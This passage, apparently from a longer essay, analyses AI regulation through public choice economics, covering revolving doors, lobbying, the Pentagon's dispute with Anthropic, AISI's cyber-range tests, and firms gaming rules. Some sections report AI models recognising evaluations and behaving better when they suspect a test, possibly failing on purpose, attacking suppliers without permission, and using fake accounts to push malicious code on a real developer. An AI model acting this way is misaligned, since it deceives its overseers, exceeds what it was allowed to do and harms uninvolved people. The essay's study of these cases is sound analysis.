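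The results for lawyers and examiners can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left with lawyers who didn't, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Suppose one examiner grants 70% of all applications, while another grants 60% overall but 69% of those from a firm she would like to join. The second examiner is stricter than the first but is also biased toward that firm. An SEC lawyer could likewise be tough on nearly everyone but gentle with one future employer, and we couldn't tell from her average.

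Former officials can also influence their former colleagues. When the SEC questions a company's filings, it sends a comment letter, and the company may have to amend the filings. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than companies that used other lawyers, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023). Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for the difference. They may have used their friendships with SEC staff, or they may simply have known what the staff would accept.

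None of these researchers showed that anyone struck a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm, would leave the same pattern in the data. An article in ProMarket describes how this could happen at the SEC, whose lawyers deal with defence lawyers throughout a case but hardly ever meet the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors. The SEC's lawyers may come to share the defence lawyers' hostility to investor lawsuits without wanting a job.

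### Whether public servants care more

Leeson assumed that his officials had some concern for the public. Researchers who try to measure this concern call it public service motivation, a term James Perry and Lois Wise introduced in 1990 for motives, such as civic duty, that are grounded mainly in public institutions. In surveys, government workers usually report more of it than employees of private firms do. But people who have taken a lower-paid public job have a reason to attribute that choice to idealism.

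Experimenters get round this by giving people a chance to cheat. In a 2017 study, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked 669 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private, and paid them according to the numbers they reported. About a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time. Those who cheated were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also tried the game on government nurses and found that cheating predicted fraudulent absence from work. But Sebastian Barfort and colleagues, who used a similar game in Denmark, reported in 2019 that the more honest students were more likely to want public jobs.

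Officials may differ from business people because different people apply for the jobs, even if holding office changes nobody. Corrupt governments may attract people who hope to profit from corruption, while clean ones put them off. Such a difference in who applies would go some way towards meeting the burden of proof that Brennan and Buchanan set. But it could make officials either more or less honest than business people, so a supporter of an AI agency can't assume that the agency's staff would be more honest.

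Higher pay doesn't necessarily attract less public-spirited people. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a Mexican government programme that advertised the same jobs at either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month, choosing at random which places got the higher wage. In 2013 they reported that the higher wage drew abler applicants who were at least as public-spirited. An AI agency could probably pay more without losing its idealists, although an evaluator whom a frontier developer wants to hire faces a much bigger temptation than a Mexican field worker does.

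### Industry influence on AI officials

The evidence about AI officials is much thinner. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (getting officials to work on some problems rather than others), and thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies managing what officials learn. Seven mentioned the industry's prestige, and seven its influence over the media.

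The counts show which channels experts thought of, and these may not be the ones that work. But most of them would influence a sincere official as well as a selfish one. If a developer's researchers are the most impressive people an official meets, she may adopt their priorities because she wants to get things right.

Jason and Susan Yackee had found something similar in a 2006 study of more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change the final rules as businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. The businesses may have had more power or sent in better evidence.

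The experts' fear of weak or missing rules has only partly come true. California and New York passed safety laws over opposition from parts of the industry, and federal officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. But many investors and developers had wanted the federal government to stop the states from regulating AI, and the December 2025 executive order gave them part of what they wanted.

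The industry has also spent far more on politics since the interviews. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million. Much larger sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who prefer light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

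These donors are on opposite sides, so they are hard to describe as one industry capturing its regulator. They are also paying to influence legislators, not agency staff. Legislators set an agency's powers and budget, so an official with excellent motives may still lack the authority to act on them.

Several people have moved between developers and AI agencies. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. A job history can reveal little about an official's motives. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit research organisation and had warned publicly that AI might take over from humans, so loyalty to OpenAI probably doesn't explain his move to the institute.

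The patent results give more reason to worry about evaluators who haven't left yet. An evaluator has only a few possible employers at the frontier, and she knows whose model she is testing. But a developer may want to hire her because she is good at finding dangerous behaviour, and she can only prove that by finding some. Researchers could see which effect is stronger by comparing how evaluators treated the developers that later hired them with how they treated other developers. There are still very few cases, though, because the oldest of these agencies dates from 2023.

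Hiring officials can even hurt a company when a new administration takes office. Semafor reported in 2025 that Trump officials had criticised Anthropic for recruiting Kelly and others from the Biden administration.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An official who resists the industry may still have to obey a president. Stigler's theory is mainly about what companies want from regulators, but politicians also want things from regulators, and sometimes use their power against a company. Restricting job moves between agencies and industry would not prevent this.

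Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's later account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Amodei until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

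The department had a serious argument. A commander can't plan around a system whose supplier decides which lawful missions it will perform, and voters can replace a president but not the head of Anthropic. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing national security work.

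But a customer with that fear could have bought from someone else. The label also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally in making a parallel designation under a different law, because it was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. In March, she had noted a complaint in the department's own records about the company's "hostile manner through the press".

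Evidence of motive is rarely this direct. Officials wrote down a reason, and a lawsuit made it public. They may also have had a real security worry, and the appeals court found ample support for one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

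The June restrictions on Anthropic's models seem to reflect worry about the models rather than a grudge, even though the government and Anthropic were already in court. The White House reportedly put pressure on OpenAI too, which had no comparable quarrel with the government. However, officials who had both motives would have acted the same way.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked developers to stop using AI for cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. The NSA was also considering tougher rules, under which staff doing sensitive work would need government security clearances, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses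 in encryption, and the agency would see any important discovery first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that every company had paused, but explains why officials were alarmed. The developers had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

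In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, but didn't mention a pause. Sam Altman said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

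Critics doubt that the restrictions can work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies will do the research if American ones can't. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The other source said that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Even the joint statement includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

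A public choice economist would notice that the NSA could gain from these rules even if the public didn't. It is the government's main code-breaking agency, and an early look at every new weakness would help it read other people's messages until somebody fixed it. But on 2 December the agency publicly urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that doesn't share the weaknesses, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. The warning is better evidence of the NSA's motives than the request for a pause, because by issuing it the NSA gave up an advantage that an agency interested only in eavesdropping would have kept. It is not conclusive, though, since news of OpenAI's pause had come out two days earlier and the secret may not have lasted much longer.

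VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but approves of how officials have handled the encryption problem. He may be right about these officials, but secrecy removes the conditions that made cooperation easier in the ten-year example and that give Carpenter's officials a selfish reason to do good work. People outside the government can't tell whether an official blocked a model because it is dangerous or to punish the developer.

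## What AI regulators can find out

An official who wants only to protect the public can still approve a dangerous model, or block a harmless one, because she doesn't know enough about it. Sometimes the developer knows something it hasn't told her, for example that the model deleted files during an internal trial. Sometimes nobody knows yet, as when researchers can't predict how a model will behave in untested situations. And some knowledge is scattered among thousands of users, who each know what the model is worth to their own business but little about its worth to others.

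People who say that governments don't know enough to regulate AI may mean that developers have the information, that nobody has discovered it yet, or that it is scattered among too many people to collect. The remedies differ. A law can make developers hand over their records, but if nobody has discovered a fact, the agency has to do the research or pay for it. Hayek argued that no central body can ever collect the scattered knowledge. If he is right, an agency should avoid decisions that depend on it.

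### Staff, money and access

The agencies started with very unequal resources. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised jobs for experienced researchers at up to £145,000. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly an eighth as much, and the general federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy. That year it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help evaluating models. Frontier developers often pay researchers several times as much as any of the three agencies.

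Money helps an agency less if the developer won't give it proper access to the model. Developers normally add filters that block dangerous requests, so an outsider who asks a model to attack a network may learn only that the filter works. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch these filters off and measure what the model itself can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model only when its developer agrees. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

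Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report that Kelly relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers are American companies. AISI therefore needs goodwill from a foreign government as well as from the developers. The EU has legal powers to evaluate models, which should make its access more secure, but its staff still have to know what to look for.

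An agency in AISI's position also has a reason to soften its reports on the models it tests. AISI has so far published some unwelcome results anyway. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of its next model in November. One case can't rule out softer reporting elsewhere, especially since outsiders never see the findings an agency leaves out.

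### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI tested that pre-release model on Zero Energy, a cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as the institute's hardest so far.

AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps separate systems of user accounts for its offices, network managers and researchers, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software that looks for intruders. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one didn't.

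Each model began on a computer connected to the network but had no network account. AISI gave it the goal of recovering the scrambled form of the password belonging to the chief administrator of the research systems, but no hints about how to do so.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
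| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

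*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier than it would be in real life: the models had their safeguards off, no human or AI defenders responded, one important Windows protection didn't run, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pass as machines already inside the network and so skip the outer defences. However, the models might have done better with a person guiding them or a larger budget.

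These numbers therefore don't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a real bank. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the older model failed every time on the same range. The results also gave some outside support to OpenAI's earlier rating of both Astra models as "Critical", its label for the most serious cyber capabilities. AISI concluded that the rating was justified, based on a test that OpenAI hadn't designed.

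This is good evidence against the claim that public bodies can't test frontier models at all. The testing took specialist staff and outside help, but at the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, far less than five months of engineers' salaries. People who can design a good test are the scarce resource.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

The Zero Energy test was solved almost immediately. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

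AISI's earlier ranges had lasted only a little longer. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. By May, according to AISI, a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. By November two models could reliably get into a network with far better defences.

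When every new model succeeds on a range, the success rate no longer shows which is more dangerous, though time and cost still can for a while. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but the newer one needed little more than a third of the time. Eventually the agency needs a harder range, and if it takes another five months to build one, it may have no good test for the models that come out in the meantime. If a legislature pays for a set of tests only once, those tests will soon be useless.

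A test result can be useful even after the test has stopped being hard. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, in cyber capabilities. The gap had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. People who download a model can easily get round its safeguards. If the gap between open and closed models holds, testing a closed model in November gives hospitals and banks some idea of what any competent criminal will be able to run by the following summer. That warning helps them even if the agency could not have blocked the closed model.

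### Models that suspect a test

A model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the situation, though a model with that ability might hide it by failing on purpose. In a test of how a model tends to behave, a model that declines a chance to do something harmful may be harmless, or it may have guessed that someone was watching.

Many models now consider whether they are being tested. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, takes the figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers the question may not conclude that it is being tested, and a model that does conclude this may still behave as it would anywhere else.

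The LessWrong contributor cheema separates these possibilities by distinguishing evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it recognises one. An agency can tolerate a lot of awareness if the model is invariant. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic did look inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

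A hypothetical example shows how much the missing estimate can matter. Suppose half of all new models would do something harmful in real use, given the opportunity. A single test run catches such a model 80% of the time, provided the model does not identify it as a test, and harmless models always pass.

- After one clean run, the chance that the model is harmful falls from 50% to about 17%.
- Now suppose that harmful models suspect a test in 96% of runs and behave well whenever they do. A run catches one only about 3% of the time, and a clean run leaves the chance at about 49%.
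- A hundred clean runs would bring it down to about 4%, if each run gave the model a fresh chance of suspecting nothing.

The last condition probably isn't met. A model may behave as it would outside a test only in dull scenarios where it could not do much harm, and repeating those a thousand times would reveal little. The agency would learn more from scenarios that look like ordinary work. It could build these from records of how people use the model, but developers hold most of those records.

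AISI has seen what a model may do when its actions affect real people. In July 2026, it was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with the filters off and had given it internet access, because a human attacker would have that too. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes.

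In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as serious evidence even when the model says it thought the situation was simulated.

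If models behave better when they recognise a test, passing becomes somewhat weaker evidence of safety, though a failed test keeps most of its value as evidence. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the developers had trained them better or the models had recognised the test. Both organisations have excellent staff and had access to the model, so it seems nobody knows the answer, and a law that forced Anthropic to disclose more would help only a little.

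The incident also counts against AISI's competence, since its own experiment put outsiders at risk. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it also limited the models' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI could have avoided the mistake by never running such tests, but then it wouldn't have learned how the model behaves.

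### Letting Boeing check its own aircraft

An agency that lacks experts can rely on experts employed by the industry. The best-known precedent is American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees understand the aircraft better than most officials do, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

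The FAA relied more and more on Boeing while certifying the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first given Boeing responsibility for 28 of the project's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

One part of the design was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The original version could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, based on a single sensor's reading. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

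People inside Boeing already knew much of what could have prevented the crashes. That knowledge didn't reach the officials who needed it, partly because the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA also had to think about their employer. In 2020, a House of Representatives committee cited a Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

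In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that without delegation the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He had an interest in defending the system, but Congress seems to have found his general point convincing. In 2020 it kept delegation but tightened the rules, for example by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf.

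An AI agency that let developers run its evaluations would face the same trade-off with less evidence to draw on. The FAA's 45 supervisors could use decades of crash investigations to decide which questions to ask. Officials who supervise AI developers have a few years of evidence about models that change every few months, so they would find it harder to notice that a developer's report had left something out. The 737 MAX also suggests that delegation is most dangerous when a product changes after the regulator has reviewed it. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had looked at an early description of it, and a developer can change a model far more easily than Boeing could change an aircraft.

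In AISI's work on Zero Energy, OpenAI supplied the model, but AISI chose the task and decided what counted as success. AISI got extra expertise from SpecterOps, a company that doesn't train frontier models. An agency can therefore get expertise from outside the company it is examining. This is easier for hacking, which has many independent experts, than for questions such as how a training method affects a model's honesty, where many of the experts work for developers.

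### What companies tell regulators in writing

Officials can also learn from public comments. Before an American agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Critics worry that companies use this stage for "information capture", overwhelming officials with so much technical material that nobody else can compete.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies flood officials with evidence. If companies did, their comments should have been full of references. The team examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to pick out the sources each comment cited, and checked its work against comments they had labelled by hand.

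Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments of equal length from businesses. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many as businesses, government bodies about 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only private individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did, and businesses mostly cited websites.

Businesses also weren't reliably different from other groups in how often they cited themselves, which they did in about half of their comments. Across all groups, 38 commenters of various kinds accounted for 55% of the self-citations. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

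Citations are a poor measure of what developers know and officials don't. A developer might write that its filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests in an internal trial. That claim may matter more to the agency than 50 references, but it wouldn't count as a citation, and no university could check it. Companies may also leave the formal evidence to their trade associations, whose comments cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies' own comments.

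Even a well-informed comment may not change much. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to make their rules easier to defend in court. Comments can bring an AI agency useful published research from people with no commercial interest, but the agency will have to get a developer's internal results some other way.

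### What only the users know

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek describes knowledge that nobody publishes because it is too local, such as which machine in a factory stands idle or which customer can wait. In his example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. Each person compares the new price with his own circumstances. A planner who wanted to cut the use of tin as sensibly would have to learn all those circumstances first, and they would have changed by the time he had finished.

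Some proposals for AI would put an agency in the planner's position. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations. Suppose an agency ran a similar scheme, and ten organisations wanted an unfiltered model to look for weaknesses in their own networks. Access is worth $1 million to one of them, $2 million to the next, and so on up to $10 million. The agency decides that only five can have it safely. If it knew the values, it could choose the top five, who would gain a total of $40 million. If it chose at random, the expected gain would be $27.5 million. Asking the applicants wouldn't reveal the values, because each will claim to need the model desperately.

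An auction would reveal more, as Hayek would expect, but it would measure what applicants can pay. A hospital might bid less than a bank even though a successful attack would endanger its patients. A criminal gang might outbid both, so the agency would still have to find out who the bidders were. The bids would also not reflect any harm to outsiders.

How much an agency needs to know about users depends on what it has to decide. The risky model in the earlier example had a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, or $50 million on average. If officials are confident that the total gain to everyone from its release would be between $10 million and $30 million, they can refuse it without a more precise estimate. If the gain could be anywhere from $20 million to $200 million, they can't make a sensible decision, however good their hacking tests are. Hayek's objection is therefore weak against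 an agency that stops only extreme dangers, and much stronger against one that weighs the harms and benefits of every release.

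## How regulation changes the behaviour of AI companies and governments

An agency that knew exactly how dangerous today's models are could still misjudge a new rule, because it would only know how people behaved before the rule existed. When a rule makes one option less attractive, people look for another, which may be safer or more dangerous. Even AI models may adapt, by behaving better when they recognise a test. An adviser who assumes that an intervention changes nothing else in society ignores these responses.

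### Safer cars and riskier driving

In the late 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the equipment. In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), Sam Peltzman objected that these studies ignored how drivers would respond. A driver in a hurry weighs the time she saves against the chance of getting hurt. If a crash becomes less likely to kill her, she has less reason to drive slowly.

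The engineers' estimate means that the equipment cut deaths by a sixth. If drivers then had 20% more crashes, as many of them would die as before. A padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so about 20% more of them would die.

Peltzman concluded that the regulations had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers' behaviour had cancelled part of the benefit and that buyers would have wanted some of the equipment anyway. His data over time suggested that the regulations saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents. His comparison between states didn't show this pattern.

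Later research has mostly contradicted him. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some signs of riskier driving, but the equipment saved far more lives than the riskier driving took. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that wearing seat belts reduced deaths by less than the government had estimated, but they found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

A rule may or may not fail when people adapt to it. But AI developers probably adapt to regulation more than drivers adapt to car safety rules, because a driver may hardly notice a padded dashboard, while a developer can pay lawyers and engineers to study every clause of a law that might cost it millions.

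### A minimum standard that lowers safety

A rule for one company can also change what another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company, the adapter, that prepares it for a particular use, such as reading medical records. First the developer and then the adapter can pay to improve the product's performance and safety. They share the revenue, which grows with performance and safety. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the adapter's finished product, or both.

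To put their simplest case in dollars, suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding *n* points costs a company *n*²/100 million dollars, so 10 points cost $1 million and 50 points cost $25 million. Performance works the same way, and none of the rules below affects it. Profits are in millions of dollars and include what each company earns from performance.

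| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 40 for the finished product | 0 | 40 | 40 | 38.75 | 22.75 |
| 60 for the finished product | 0 | 60 | 60 | 48.75 | 12.75 |
| 40 for the developer's model | 40 | 25 | 65 | 35.25 | 45 |
| 50 for the model, 100 for the product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 43.75 | 43.75 |

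With no rule, the developer and the adapter each stop at 25 points of safety, because the next point would cost them more than the half-million dollars they would get back. The developer's share of the revenue from safety is then $25 million, or $18.75 million after costs. If the law requires 40 points in the finished product, the developer can add none, let the adapter supply all 40, and receive $20 million at no cost. The rule then reduces total safety from 50 points to 40.

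A minimum of 30 would change nothing, because the developer would get only $15 million by leaving the work to the adapter. In this example, a rule on the finished product backfires only if the minimum is between 37.5 and 50. Minimums above 50 raise safety, but the adapter pays for it and may give up if the minimum is too high.

Both companies earn more when the law sets a strict minimum safety standard for each than when there is no rule. Without a rule, each does too little safety work because it gets only half the revenue that its own work brings in. They could promise each other to do more, but the adapter moves last and would profit by breaking its promise. The law makes that promise credible by requiring the adapter to do the work.

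Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak rule on the adapter backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without it. In the simulations, letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares did not prevent this. A minimum for the developer alone never backfires, but minimums for both companies can backfire if the developer's is too low.

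This is awkward for Dean Ball, who would rather regulate what people do with AI models than the models themselves, because weak rules on use are the ones that can backfire in the theoretical model. SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models put duties on developers, where the theoretical model gives less reason to worry.

The evidence is entirely theoretical, though. The model has one developer with no rivals, and the company adapting the developer's AI can only add safety, whereas researchers have found that adapting a real AI model can weaken its safeguards. The result also requires customers who pay for safety. Companies may spend almost nothing on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, and in that case a weak rule would displace little voluntary effort.

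### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Developers can also try to arrange their work so that a rule doesn't apply to it. Public records or the parties' own statements confirm some of the ways of doing this. Journalists have reported others from unnamed sources, and some are guesses based on what companies stand to gain.

If a law requires tests before release, a developer can postpone the release and use the model internally. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that Anthropic made substantial use of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it. But these examples don't show that either company delayed release to avoid regulation.

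Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies have debated keeping future models in-house permanently. Their motive was reportedly the danger of the models, so the idea that developers would do this to escape a law remains conjecture.

Whatever a regulator's motive for blocking a model's release, the unreleased model can still do harm. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that thieves might copy such a model, staff might release it by accident, or the developer may use it to build a more capable successor. If approval takes 90 days, the developer's researchers can use the new model throughout, while hospitals and banks defend their networks with the old one.

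METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends testing models earlier and forecasting their abilities better, instead of adding more tests before release. *Attaching requirements to model releases*, a LessWrong post, argues that making a release wait for safety paperwork has large downsides because companies are often in a great rush at that point.

A law can directly cover how developers use their own models internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, so a developer can't escape that duty by cancelling a release. The duty is harder to enforce than rules for released models, because officials may not know that an unreleased model exists.

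### Staying under a threshold

Many laws apply only to companies above a certain size, which gives companies a reason to stay just below it. One example from outside AI is French labour law, where many rules begin at 50 employees. In 2016 Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen documented an unusually large number of firms just below that size.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

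A developer might get under a computing threshold without making its model less capable. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several techniques, such as having a model use more computing to answer each question. Within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per answer can make up for a hundredfold cut in training computation. A model that would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train might need only 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the European threshold.

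It is conjecture that developers would do this to avoid regulation. They have commercial reasons to use the same techniques, so a model just under the line would be weak evidence of motive. The revenue threshold gives no incentive to limit sales to a company that already earns tens of billions of dollars. It matters more to a start-up with revenue of $480 million, which might delay a product until January to keep this year's sales below the limit.

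*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that, if governments use computing thresholds at all, they use them as a simple first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. The EU has some of this flexibility, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below its threshold. Companies then gain less by staying under the threshold, but officials have more discretion, which gives interest groups more reason to lobby them. Whether a legislator prefers this discretion to a fixed threshold will depend on whether they worry more about evasion or capture.

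### The European research exemption

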